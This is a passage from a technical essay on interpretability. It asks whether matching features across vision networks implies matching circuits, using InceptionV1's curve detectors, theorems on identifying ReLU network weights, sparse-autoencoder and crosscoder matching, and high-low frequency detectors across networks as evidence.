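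Braun and colleagues found a more general version of this effect. Among all the perfect solutions of a two-layer linear network, those with the smallest total squared weights have the same pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer, and differ only by rotations and reflections. Requiring networks to withstand random noise in their weights imposes a similar restriction, though noise in the inputs does not. The researchers' simulations suggest that these principles carry over to nonlinear networks. Training may therefore push networks towards a common circuit even when matching features would permit several, so connectivity convergence may be more common than the algebra alone suggests. The similarity of weights across trained image networks still has to be measured directly.

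### Weight differences that do not count

Some differences in weights are just differences in bookkeeping. In a ReLU network, these come from reordering and rescaling units. In symbols, with P a reordering and M a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors,

W₁ → M P W₁,  b₁ → M P b₁,  W₂ → W₂ P⁻¹ M⁻¹

where W₁ leads into the layer and W₂ out of it. One way to put matched units on a common scale is to divide each activation by its standard deviation. Circuits A and B remain different after any such adjustment. The second unit of B switches on at x = −3, and scaling cannot move that point because it multiplies the weight and the bias by the same factor.

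In transformers, the usual design for language models, more kinds of weight changes leave the model's function the same. Transformer layers pass information through the residual stream, a list of numbers that each component reads from and adds to. Because no ReLU acts directly on the stream, one can rotate it and make the opposite rotation in every weight matrix that reads from it without changing what the model computes, provided that its normalisation steps treat all directions alike. Individual numbers in the stream then have no special status, so comparing them one by one across two models makes little sense.

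*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, an unreplicated preprint by Jordan McCann, presents evidence that this freedom matters in practice. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of one small Pythia language model and applied it to eight others that differed in their random seeds. In most layers, the reconstructions were worse than guessing the average activation. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, the autoencoder recovered between 85% and 99% of the variance. The rotation helped less with individual features, whose average correlation across models rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, still far from a match.

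McCann also trained five tiny transformers to track nested brackets, giving all five the same input and output weights. Their behaviour was nearly identical. Even after a search for the best alignment, however, their internal weights differed by far more than the threshold set in advance. The effects of ablating a component in one model also predicted the effects in another only moderately well, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.69. The models therefore seem to have converged in behaviour but not in connectivity or causal structure. But each correlation rests on just ten components, and a better search might have found a closer alignment. Some of the weight differences also came from attention heads that the models barely used, where nothing in training would make the weights agree. A raw comparison of weights can therefore exaggerate how differently two networks work.

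### Recovering the weights from the function alone

A separate group of theorems, which require much less access to the network, address when a ReLU network's complete input-output function determines all its internal weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. If these results applied to curve detectors, matching upstream features would be unnecessary.

The proofs rely on the folds in a ReLU network's function, which is made of flat pieces and can change slope only where some unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, the switching points form a flat surface in the space of inputs, and the tilt of the surface gives the unit's weights up to scale. A later unit's surface bends where it crosses the surface of an earlier unit. The weight between the two units can be calculated from the amount of bending, which depends on how much the later unit's input changes when the earlier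 one switches off.

Phuong and Lampert (2020), in *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks*, used this idea to prove that some networks are unique in the required sense. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with one output, in which no layer is wider than the one before and every hidden layer has at least two units. Each such design has at least one network whose function fixes its weights. Apart from a negligible set of degenerate cases, any other network of the same design that matches it exactly throughout an open region of inputs is the same network up to reordering and rescaling. An open region is one that contains, for each of its inputs, all other inputs close enough to it.

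The theorem does not establish that trained networks are like this. Phuong and Lampert suggest that typical networks may be harder to identify, and that far more sets of weights may compute approximately the same function than exactly the same one. The example with correlated features shows why approximate agreement could be a serious problem.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, turned the geometry into a procedure for recovering weights from outputs alone. They recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks, very accurately, including in networks trained on handwritten digits. Their guarantee requires that every unit's switching produce a visible fold in the output, that the surfaces where any two connected units switch on or off cross, and that the researcher be able to query the network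 on any input. When the surfaces do not cross, the weight may be undetermined. For example, if an earlier unit is always inactive when a later one is active, slightly changing the weight between them does not affect the output. This is the same difficulty as with inhibition, and unlimited queries do not remove it.

Later work covers more designs but still requires these conditions. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) shows that if two networks satisfy a list of geometric conditions and compute the same function, they have the same weights, up to the usual adjustments. *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (2023) extends the analysis to designs whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Grillo and Montúfar's *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) covers almost every fully connected design. If the input and all hidden layers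 have a width of at least two, the design includes a network whose function determines it uniquely, and the same is true of all networks with sufficiently similar weights.

But Grillo and Montúfar also prove that in some networks, the weights can vary continuously without changing the function, even though removing any neuron would change it. These networks, too, come in whole neighbourhoods, so they are not isolated exceptions. Ambiguity can therefore remain even when a network has no spare neurons.

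Phuong and Lampert's theorem covers networks with a single output, so a shared curve detector doesn't fail to meet its conditions just because it gives only one number at each position. The part of InceptionV1 that leads from the pixels to a curve detector's pre-activation is itself a network with one output, so in principle its responses could contain enough information to determine everything upstream.

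The inputs are a much bigger problem. Photographs do not fill an open region of the space of images, because most small random changes to a photograph produce a speckled picture that no camera would take. Drawings of arcs are more controlled, but a set that varies in angle and radius covers only two dimensions out of many thousands. Tests can also miss what happens outside their range, as with the |x| circuits, where the second unit of B never folds between −3 and 3. Even on the images that researchers test, curve detectors in different networks agree only roughly, whereas the theorems assume exact agreement.

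InceptionV1 is also convolutional, whereas these results are for fully connected networks. A convolutional layer can be written as a fully connected one, but nearly all its weights would be zero and the rest would repeat from position to position. Such networks make up a negligible fraction of all fully connected networks, so a theorem that excludes negligible sets may not cover them. Rolnick and Körding note that their procedure ignores weight sharing and does not work with pooling layers, which InceptionV1 has. The difference in design between AlexNet and InceptionV1 is enough to put a comparison of the two outside Phuong and Lampert's theorem.

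### Which kinds of convergence imply which

Ablating upstream feature i by setting it to zero changes a downstream pre-activation by −wᵢhᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight between them and hᵢ is the feature's activation, as long as no other path connects them. If hᵢ is the same in two networks, equal weights produce equal effects, and equal effects imply equal weights provided that hᵢ is nonzero on at least one tested input.

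Two networks can show the same ablation effect after the ReLU and have different weights before it. For example, a detector whose pre-activation is −2 outputs zero whether an ablation lowers it by 1 or by 3. Matching ablation effects don't guarantee matching responses either. If two detectors have the same weights but different biases, their pre-activations fall by the same amount when a shared input is set to zero, but they fire on different sets of images.

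| What matches in the two networks | What follows | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Responses of one feature | Nothing definite about its wiring | None |
| Responses of some upstream features and of the downstream one | Nothing definite about the weights between them | None |
| Responses of all upstream features and the downstream pre-activation | The weights and biases between them | Exact match; invertible covariance |
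| The weight between two features, and the upstream feature's responses | The direct effect of setting that feature to zero, measured on the downstream pre-activation | Common scale |
| That direct effect, and the upstream feature's responses | The weight between the two features | Common scale; feature active on some tested input |
| All weights and biases from the input to the feature | Responses on every input, and the effects of any matching intervention up to that feature | Same design; reordering and rescaling allowed |

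The third row is the only way to get from responses to weights without an intervention, and it is sensitive to small mismatches. A close resemblance can still leave differences in the weights, as Truong and Phan found with five networks that classified digits. The last hidden layers of these networks had all converged towards the same simple geometry. After aligning the layers and subtracting what the networks had in common, Truong and Phan could still tell which network a given set of output weights had come from, in all 20 ordered pairs.

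The comparisons of curve detectors that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 belong in the first row. To reach the third row, researchers would need a second network in which they had matched every channel that feeds the curve detectors. By then they would already have both networks' weights and could compare them directly.

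## Testing the curve circuit in InceptionV1's own weights

InceptionV1's weights are public, so researchers can check K against the network it describes. Most of the evidence comes from reading the weights. The researchers who proposed K also built a curve-detecting network by hand. Later studies have changed the list of features K must cover.

### From edges to curves

The circuit runs from the Gabor filters of conv2d0, through detectors for edges and short lines, to the line detectors and early curve detectors of mixed3a. These are the main inputs to the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. Olah and colleagues also mention a long tail of smaller connections to other features.

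When an early and a full curve detector prefer the same orientation, the 5×5 grid of weights between them contains a curve of positive weights surrounded by zeros and small negative weights. For example, an arch in the image activates the early arch detector at several points along its length. The positive weights to the full arch detector lie at those points, so the contributions add up. Scattered fragments of arches would mostly land on zeros or negative weights. An early detector that prefers arches tilted slightly to the left often has stronger positive weights on the left side of the grid, where a segment of the arch is tilted that way. Early detectors for the opposite orientation, a U shape, have negative weights at every point along the arch.

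The inhibition may serve to remove an unwanted response. Early curve detectors respond weakly to curves of the opposite orientation, whereas the mixed3b detectors do not. To use invented numbers, suppose an early arch detector E responds with 1 to an arch and 0.3 to a U, and the early U detector O does the reverse. One could build a full arch detector from them in at least three ways:

| Pre-activation of the full detector | Arch | U | Blank image |
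|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| E − O | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0 |
| E − 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 |

The first design still fires at a U. The other two have identical outputs after the ReLU, although one uses inhibition and the other only a negative bias. Their pre-activations differ: the U has the lowest of the three images with inhibition, while the blank image has the lowest with only a bias. In neuron 379, curves facing the wrong way produce the lowest pre-activations, while images without arcs tend to produce values near zero. A bias alone would not explain this, so it is fairly good evidence that the real detector uses inhibition. The negative weights from opposing early detectors are an obvious source of that inhibition, though other inputs could contribute.

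The pattern of weights also rotates with the detector's orientation, which Olah and colleagues call an equivariant circuit. Someone who has described the wiring of one curve detector can therefore check the description by rotating it and seeing whether it fits the other nine. A pattern that appears in all ten is unlikely to be a coincidence that somebody noticed among thousands of weights. But finding it in all ten does little to separate K from a rival. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so if the network had learned a different circuit for one orientation, it would probably have learned rotated copies of that circuit for the others.

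### What the seven arguments can distinguish

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these units detect curves. They presented the arguments, several of which come from visual neuroscience, as a general toolkit for testing claims about features. To judge K, we need to know which of these arguments would have come out differently if the detectors had the same responses but a different circuit.

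| Argument | What the researchers did | What it bears on | Would a rival circuit pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualization | Adjusted an image to make the unit fire more, and obtained curves | Responses | Almost certainly |
| 2. Dataset examples | Looked at the ImageNet images that make the unit fire | Responses | Yes |
| 3. Synthetic examples | Drew curves, straight lines and sharp corners | Responses | Yes |
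| 4. Joint tuning | Rotated images, and saw one detector's response fall as the next one's rose | Responses | Yes |
| 5. Feature implementation | Read a curve-detecting algorithm from the weights into the unit | Construction | Only if it fits the same weights |
| 6. Feature use | Checked how later units for circles, spirals and 3D curvature use the detectors | Role in later layers | Yes |
| 7. Handwritten circuit | Set the weights of a new network by hand and compared its detectors | Whether the algorithm works | Yes, if the algorithm works |

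The first four arguments depend only on how the unit's activation varies with the image. Feature visualization is a slight exception, because it produces images unlike any photograph, and two circuits that agree on photographs might disagree on those images. Olah and colleagues say that feature visualization establishes a causal link, since everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more. That link is between the image and the neuron, and it doesn't show which units in between carry the effect.

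The sixth argument concerns the weights leaving the detectors. If later layers use a unit to detect circles and spirals, the unit is less likely to be, say, a fur detector that happens to correlate with curves. But a circle detector could use a curve detector in the same way whether the curve detector got its input from early curve detectors, line detectors, or both.

Only the fifth argument concerns how InceptionV1 builds the feature. Rival accounts of the circuit have to fit the same weights, so any dispute would be about which weights matter. Olah and colleagues concluded from all seven arguments that curves cause the neurons to fire, that each neuron responds to a different range of angles, and that other stimuli that excite them are either rare or weak. These conclusions are all about the neurons' responses. They were using the circuit as evidence for the feature, and someone who cites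 all seven arguments in support of K would mostly be citing evidence for F.

### The network built by hand

The seventh argument is the most unusual. In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah described it as a clean-room reimplementation of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. In software, a clean-room reimplementation rebuilds a program from a description of what it does, without copying the original code. Here, a small Python program filled in the weights of a neural network based on the researchers' understanding of the curve circuit, without any training. The resulting network has around 50,000 parameters.

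*Curve Circuits* compares the artificial detectors with those of InceptionV1 by measuring how strongly each set of neurons responds to synthetic curves with a range of radii and orientations. The artificial neurons approximate InceptionV1's across the range, but they are less robust to colour and texture.

This result shows that the algorithm in K is enough to detect drawn curves. That is a real achievement, because a verbal account of a circuit can sound convincing and still leave out a necessary step. To write the program, the researchers had to specify every connection, and the resulting detectors responded in roughly the right way.

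It also shows that a network with weights other than the learned ones can have nearly the same curve detectors, which counts against any strict version of the idea that a feature determines its wiring. But the researchers designed this second network to use the same families of neurons and the same pattern of excitation and inhibition as the first, so it shows only that the exact weights can vary, not that a substantially different algorithm would work as well.

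A second hand-built network could test that. Its final detectors would take input only from lines, arranged at successive angles along an arc. Short lines at the right angles and positions make up a curve, so the network might also respond well to drawn curves. If it matched InceptionV1 as closely as the first network did, we would learn little from the first network's success about which of the two algorithms InceptionV1 uses. If it did much worse, the comparison would support K.

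One could also replace the learned neurons in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measure how well the network classifies photographs. This would be a harder test than drawings, because the later layers would have to use the new signals. But a rival circuit that produced equally good signals would also pass, so finding out how the learned detectors work requires intervening on the learned weights.

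The Python program's weaker performance on colour and texture may be more informative than the match. InceptionV1's detectors handle both, so they presumably have some mechanisms that it lacked. Some of these could be in the connections that K does not explain.

### Small weights and a missing ReLU

K leaves many small weights unexplained. Each curve detector has 6,400 expanded weights, one for each of the 256 channels of mixed3a at each of 25 positions. Suppose 200 of them equal 1 and the other 6,200 have a size of 0.05. If every input has an activation of 1, the large weights contribute 200. The small weights would contribute 310 if they all had the same sign, but typically only about 4 if their signs were random, since 0.05 × √6,200 ≈ 3.9.

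These numbers are invented, but they show why the tail can't be dismissed just because its weights are small. Its effect depends on whether the weights work together, and training could have made them do so. Some of the tail also comes from neurons nobody has identified. Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with coverage of around 80% in the early layers.

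The expanded weights have a problem of their own, because they leave out the ReLU in the bottleneck. Let a be the activation of an early arch detector and c that of an early U detector, and suppose their expanded weights to a full arch detector are 1 and −1. At least two circuits would give these values. In one, a and c feed the same bottleneck unit, with weights of 1 and −1, and that unit excites the full detector. In another, a and c feed separate bottleneck units, and the unit for c has a negative weight to the full detector.

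| a | c | Prediction from expanded weights | Shared bottleneck unit | Separate bottleneck units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |

With a shared unit, the U detector can cancel excitation from the arch detector but cannot push the full detector lower than a blank image would, as it can with separate units. The expanded weights are identical in both cases, so plotting them would show the same inhibition. The very negative pre-activations of neuron 379 suggest that at least some of its inhibition comes through separate units. Both layers of weights are available, so examining them separately could show how much.

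### Changes to the list of parts

A circuit account has to name the features it connects, and the list for curves has changed twice. K covered ten neurons, so the extra curve features that Gorton found with a sparse autoencoder need wiring diagrams too. Researchers can compute the weights into these features by combining the weights into the neurons, so the earlier work is still useful, but studying the neurons one at a time would not have revealed the features.

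The explanation of the earlier layers may change as well. Gorton looked at a neuron in conv2d1 that the original researchers could not categorise. Her autoencoder decomposed it into features for brightness gradients in several directions, colour contrast and complex Gabor filters. If this is typical, some of the connections that Olah and colleagues could not explain may make sense if described as connections between features instead of neurons. She offered these results as examples in a very early report and did not try to show systematically that they were typical.

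Her first autoencoder for mixed3b covered only the 5×5 branch because she expected each feature to stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. When she trained another on the whole of mixed3b, she found no feature that lay entirely in the 5×5 branch, and the most specialised had about 80% of its positive weight there. Curve detectors were among the most specialised, but part of a curve feature may still reach mixed3b through the 1×1, 3×3 or pooling branches, which the 5×5 weight pictures do not cover. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) found examples of features spread across layers as well.

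Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, argue in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) that the curve neurons and the autoencoder features are both fragments of one closed loop in activation space, where position along the loop corresponds to the curve's orientation. Their method replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions that switch on and off together. With blocks of 16 dimensions, one block responded to curves at every orientation. They regard the many separate curve features as an artefact of the sparse autoencoder.

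To see how the block encodes orientation, they drew curves at angles around the full circle and broke the block's activity into Fourier harmonics, waves that repeat a whole number of times per turn. The first harmonic repeats once, so it distinguishes an arch from a U. The second repeats every 180 degrees, so it has the same value for both, and the third repeats every 120 degrees. These three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the block's variance. Because enough harmonics can describe any pattern, they also compared the result with a random baseline. The real block looked very different.

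K could still be correct under this change of vocabulary. Suppose the weight from an early curve detector to a full one equals cos Δ, where Δ is the angle between their preferred orientations. The weight is then 1 when the orientations match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. We can describe this in terms of neurons, with early detectors exciting full detectors of similar orientation and inhibiting those of opposing orientation. We can also say that the full detector responds to the first harmonic of the early family's activity. Both descriptions could be right, since they describe the same weights.

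The evidence from InceptionV1 does not show that the separate features are only artefacts. Fel and colleagues studied the network's activations, but its weights determine whether mixed4a reads the curve family as one loop or mostly reads particular stretches of it.

### Automatic searches for circuits

Researchers found the curve circuit by hand, which leaves some doubt about whether they picked out the connections that matter. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raised this doubt about a diagram that builds a car detector from windows, wheels and car bodies. The diagram leaves out every other connection into the detector, and they asked what justifies that choice and how much of the detector's behaviour the diagram preserves.

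They answered by deleting connections and measuring the result. Their program scores each kernel (the small grid of weights between two channels) by how much it seems to affect a chosen feature, then removes the lowest-scoring kernels without retraining the network. They tried this on 60 randomly chosen filters in each of several networks, including Inception, and compared activations before and after on 2,000 images. For one AlexNet filter with 12,864 upstream kernels, a circuit of just 13 produced activations highly correlated with the originals.

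This suggests that short circuit diagrams can capture a lot of what a feature does, but it does not show that the other 12,851 kernels contribute nothing in the intact network. Responses can correlate highly even when the wiring is quite different, as with the line and curve detectors that correlated at 0.995, and correlation is unaffected by changes in the overall scale of the response. Hamblin and colleagues also found that scores based on gradients preserved features better than scores based on the size of the weights. That matters for K, which started from the large weights.

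In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) searched InceptionV1 for the car circuit that Olah and colleagues had found by hand. Their method scores a pair of neurons in neighbouring layers by multiplying the earlier neuron's activation by its influence on the later one, averaged over example images. It keeps the neurons with the highest scores and goes back and forth through the layers until the selection stops changing. Given 100 photographs of cars, it recovered all four neurons in the original circuit and more car-detecting neurons in each of the three layers examined.

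The original account of the car circuit therefore identified its parts correctly but was incomplete. Rajaram and colleagues also disrupted the circuit by replacing activations along its paths with those from a picture of a banana. This changed the network's output on sports cars more than disrupting circuits chosen by weight size did. In a version of InceptionV1 that they retrained on pairs of objects, cutting circuits chosen by weight size had a negligible effect on accuracy.

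Those experiments used later layers and whole-object categories, so they do not show that the large weights in the curve circuit are unimportant. A curve detector's weights also form a clear geometric pattern, which is stronger evidence than their size alone. Still, the car circuit is a close precedent, since the same researchers found it by the same general approach, and a systematic search found parts they had not included.

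### Tests on the learned detectors

The published interventions on InceptionV1 mostly concern features other than curves. Olah and colleagues planned to test their account of the dog-head circuit by editing its weights. Olah also reported that removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. The published evidence for the curve circuit consists mainly of the weights, the hand-built network, and calculations of what excites neuron 379 in individual images.

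Those calculations could be extended to measure how much of the detector's pre-activation comes from the inputs named in K. On any image, each bottleneck unit is either on or off, so multiplying through the units that are on gives each input's exact contribution. It would be more informative to check how closely the named contributions follow the pre-activation across many images, and whether the remainder is small or varies systematically with something like texture, than to report a simple percentage. A percentage would be misleading because contributions can cancel. If the named inputs add 70, the rest subtract 30 and the biases subtract 10, the pre-activation is 30, and the named inputs supply more than twice the total.

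A researcher could test the geometry by editing the weights. A 5×5 grid can be rotated by exactly 90 degrees, so the researcher could rotate all the weight pictures from the early curve and line detectors and connect each one to the family member whose preferred orientation is 90 degrees further round. K predicts that the full detector's preferred orientation will also turn by 90 degrees. If the unexplained weights contribute much to the detector's response, leaving them unchanged should disrupt that turn. The researcher would have to add the new connections directly, bypassing the bottleneck, because each bottleneck unit mixes many channels and changing its weights would alter other connections too.

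Ablation could test the inhibition on its own. In the invented example with arches and U shapes, silencing the early U detectors raises the full arch detector's pre-activation on a U from −0.7 to 0.3, so it fires at curves facing the wrong way. If the real detectors did the same, that would support K's account of why they normally stay silent. If they stayed silent anyway, something else would have to be inhibiting them, possibly the small weights that nobody has explained.

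## Comparing features and circuits across vision networks

To find out whether another network shares InceptionV1's curve circuit, a researcher has to match the curve detectors in the two networks, match the features that feed them, compare the weights that connect these features in each network, and then check that silencing matched parts has matching effects. Errors in matching affect the later comparisons. If the researcher pairs the wrong units, the weights being compared will differ even if the two networks have identical circuits.

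Olah and colleagues took only the first step for curves. The Circuits researchers went further with high-low frequency detectors, and later work has compared weights and circuits in other ways.

### Matching the features

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, and their essay shows pictures of examples from AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. These designs differ a lot. VGG19 is a plain stack of small convolutions, while ResNetV2-50 is a residual network, in which groups of layers add their output to their input instead of replacing it. However, the essay has no tuning curves for the detectors outside InceptionV1, so the claim that the detectors match depends on how similar the pictures look.

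Correlating the units' responses to many images would be less subjective, but a fur detector and a dog-body detector could still look like the same feature, as Olah and colleagues warned. Adding more networks doesn't solve this. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) covers 162 models and reports dimensions that they share, and no single inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) explains the sharing. The shared dimensions are therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one design. But this is still evidence only that the models respond similarly, and if fur and dogs always appear together in the images, testing more models would not separate the two detectors.

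Some newer methods learn the matches during training. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one sparse autoencoder on three vision models at once. At each step, the program picks a model i at random and encodes its activations as a short list of active features, Z_i. It then uses that list to reconstruct the activations of every model on the same images. The training loss adds up the errors:

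L = Σ_j ‖A_j − Z_i D_j‖

Here A_j holds the activations of model j, and D_j is the dictionary that translates the shared features into those activations. The models were DinoV2, trained on unlabeled images; SigLIP, trained on images paired with text; and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. There were 6,144 shared features, all for the models' final layers.

One shared feature responds to curves in all three models, but DinoV2 responds more strongly than the others to large curves. A researcher comparing curve circuits would have to decide whether a detector that prefers large curves is the same feature as one that prefers small ones. The answer could affect the later steps of the comparison, since the two detectors might well need different inputs.

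Over a thousand of the features were active about equally often in each model. Equal frequency is weak evidence of a match, because two units could each respond to 5% of image patches but never to the same ones. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a feature was active in all three models on the same patch. For the hundred or so features that contributed most to reconstruction, this happened more than half the time. Across all features, it happened for about 27% of activations in DinoV2 and a third in each of the other two models.

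Thasarathan and colleagues point out that the training loss favours shared features, because a feature that all the models represent well reduces the total error more than a feature that only one of them has. As a check, they also trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each model. Depending on the model, between 23% and 38% of the universal features had a counterpart in the separate dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5 (an angle of less than 60 degrees). Random directions produced no such matches, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that joint training finds shared features that separate training misses. But joint training might also have merged features that the models keep apart.

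Merging two different features can lose little of their variance. Suppose model A has a fur detector and model B a dog-body detector, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is ρ. In the simplest linear case, one shared signal can account for (1 + ρ)/2 of their combined variance, which is 95% when the correlation is 0.9. If the method allows only a fixed number of active features per image, merging the two detectors frees a place for another feature, and the benefit may outweigh the 5% loss. The results would then list one universal feature instead of two different ones.

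Crosscoders have the same bias. They are related to sparse autoencoders and can learn one set of features for several layers or models. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, introduced them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) tested them on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. The crosscoders consistently learned the unshared concepts later than the shared ones. Reserving part of the feature dictionary for each model helped recover more of the unshared concepts, but usually also led to more false alarms.

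Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, reported that their crosscoder classified many features of two small language models as shared even though the directions for those features in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero. They concluded that the standard method overestimates sharing. It may, but the low similarity is not good evidence of this. The two models started from separate random initializations, so their axes need not correspond, and even identical features could point in unrelated directions.

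Dictionaries trained on a single network also vary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the language model GPT-2, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a direction whose cosine similarity to the feature was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other dictionaries, but most features reappeared in either nearly all of them or almost none.

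Matching features between networks with this method therefore needs a baseline from matching a network against itself. If only 75% of features match in that test, a 60% match between two networks is a smaller difference than it seems. Image classifiers may have a different baseline from GPT-2.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features had little effect on the model's predictions and that, as a group, they spanned nearly the same subspace each time. The dictionaries seemed to divide the same region of activation space differently. This would complicate comparing circuits, because the weight between two features depends on which directions a researcher counts as features. The curve family in InceptionV1 might have the same problem, if Fel and colleagues are right that its separate features are pieces of one loop. Comparing whole families of features would avoid some of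 this problem.

### Two ways to build a high-low frequency detector

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* matches features across networks and also compares their inputs and weights. InceptionV1 has fifteen high-low frequency detectors in layer mixed3a. They often fire where a sharp object meets a blurred background, but also respond to changes of texture within an object, such as the brushed metal of a music player next to its shiny screen. Together they cover all 360 degrees of orientation.

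The detector could either place unoriented texture units side by side or combine units that are already oriented, and the two designs would produce different weights. If the detector responds to fine texture on the left, the side-by-side design needs fine-texture units to excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, and smooth-texture units to do the reverse. In the other design, a unit that already detects the change in texture should have a stripe of positive weights down the middle, where the boundary falls.

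Schubert and colleagues looked at the weights from conv2d2 and found the side-by-side pattern. Most of the strong inputs to each detector came from two groups of neurons with opposite spatial arrangements. The same two groups fed all the detectors, and only the spatial arrangement changed with the orientation.

To check that the groups were real, they used non-negative matrix factorisation, a method for summarising a large table of numbers with a few patterns. Let W[r, c] be the weight from input neuron c to row r, where each row stands for one detector and one position in its window. The factorisation looks for

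W[r, c] ≈ S[r, 1] · C[1, c] + S[r, 2] · C[2, c]

C gives each input neuron's share in each of the two factors, and S gives the spatial pattern of each factor. The entries of C cannot be negative, but those of S can, since a group may excite a detector in one place and inhibit it in another. In an invented example with four input neurons and two positions, the factorisation is exact:

| Input neuron | Weight on left | Weight on right | Share in factor 1 (left 1, right −1) | Share in factor 2 (left −1, right 1) |
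|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine texture A | 0.9 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Fine texture B | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Smooth texture A | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Smooth texture B | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

In InceptionV1, images that strongly excite one factor look like generic fine texture, and those that excite the other look smooth. Schubert and colleagues also found that the factors' responses to wave patterns depended mainly on wavelength and hardly on orientation, as the side-by-side design requires.

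They then found high-low frequency detectors in three other networks, AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. They also found some candidates in a version of AlexNet trained on Places365. The detectors were single neurons, and those in each network together covered the full circle of orientations. Finally, they factorised the weights feeding into the detectors in AlexNet, ResNetV2-50 and an Inception variant. Each network had one factor that looked like fine texture and one that looked smooth, with nearly opposite spatial patterns.

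For the Inception variants, the published examples of the feature detectors come from InceptionV4, but the example of the circuit comes from InceptionV3. This difference doesn't affect the conclusion much.

### How good the match is

This is probably the best published evidence that an early vision circuit recurs. The main weight patterns in the other networks could have shown central stripes from oriented inputs, but they did not. However, Schubert and colleagues made several choices that could make the circuits look more alike than they are.

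The first choice was to extract two factors. This method produces two factors from any set of weights, so finding two in each network tells us little unless they also account for most of the weights. The article does not report how much they leave out. Two factors are needed partly because the shares in the table cannot be negative. If they could be, one factor with shares of 0.9, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 would reproduce every weight. We could then describe the same circuit as either two components or one component that measures fine minus smooth.

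Schubert and colleagues also treated the networks as linear where there were layers in between. They acknowledge that this is not a great approximation, but it gives a reasonable idea of how much a later neuron would change if the units in between were active. In InceptionV1, the weights from conv2d2 pass through a small bottleneck with a structure much like the factorisation, which could help explain why the two factors came out so clearly. They raise this possibility themselves and give a good answer, which is that similar factors appear in networks without the bottleneck.

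Some inputs do not fit the two factors well. Neuron 181 in conv2d2 already detects contrasts in texture and has its own spatial structure, so it is the kind of unit the other design would use. But its weights to one of the detectors lack the expected stripe and look more like those of a fine-texture unit, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. This neuron is therefore a weak counterexample, but deciding what it contributes required examining its weights separately.

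Schubert and colleagues compared the networks by eye. They did not score how similar the factors were or publish wavelength measurements for them outside InceptionV1. A useful control would be to factorise the weights leading into another oriented family, such as edge detectors, in all four networks. If that also gave one factor that looked fine-grained and one that looked smooth, the match would be less impressive.

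Even if the match is good, it covers only how the detectors take input from the layers just before them. In InceptionV1, Schubert and colleagues also traced how later neurons use the detectors. Of the 20 mixed3b neurons most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries, often regardless of which side has the finer texture. The researchers did not trace this in the other networks, so the detectors could have different uses there.

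### What "the same circuit" can mean across designs

AlexNet's high-low frequency detectors are in its second convolutional layer and take their input from the first, where most units are simple filters for edges and colours. InceptionV1's detectors take their input from the third convolutional layer, and ResNetV2-50's come after more than ten layers. Each network must therefore build the "fine texture" component differently. In AlexNet, it is presumably a sum of edge filters at several angles, whereas InceptionV1 has enough earlier layers to build texture units first. The circuits match only when traced no further back than the two components.

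Kernel size causes a similar problem. InceptionV1's curve detectors use a 5×5 convolution, but VGG19 has only 3×3 convolutions. Two of those in a row cover a 5×5 window, with 18 weights per channel path instead of 25 and a ReLU in between. No grid of weights in VGG19 corresponds directly to the 5×5 pictures in K. Multiplying the two layers together would produce one but would leave out the ReLU, as expanded weights do.

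Skip connections make circuits in residual networks harder to compare, because they create several paths between the same two features. Ignore the nonlinearities and suppose that a signal of 1 passes through two blocks, which add 20% and 25% to whatever they receive. The output is 1.2 × 1.25 = 1.5, which is the sum of four paths: 1 from the path that skips both blocks, 0.2 through the first block alone, 0.25 through the second alone, and 0.05 through both. A plain network could produce the same output with a single weight of 1.5. Silencing the unit with that weight blocks the whole signal, but silencing the first block of the residual network still leaves 1.25. The two networks have the same overall connection but differ in both their individual weights and the effects of silencing a component.

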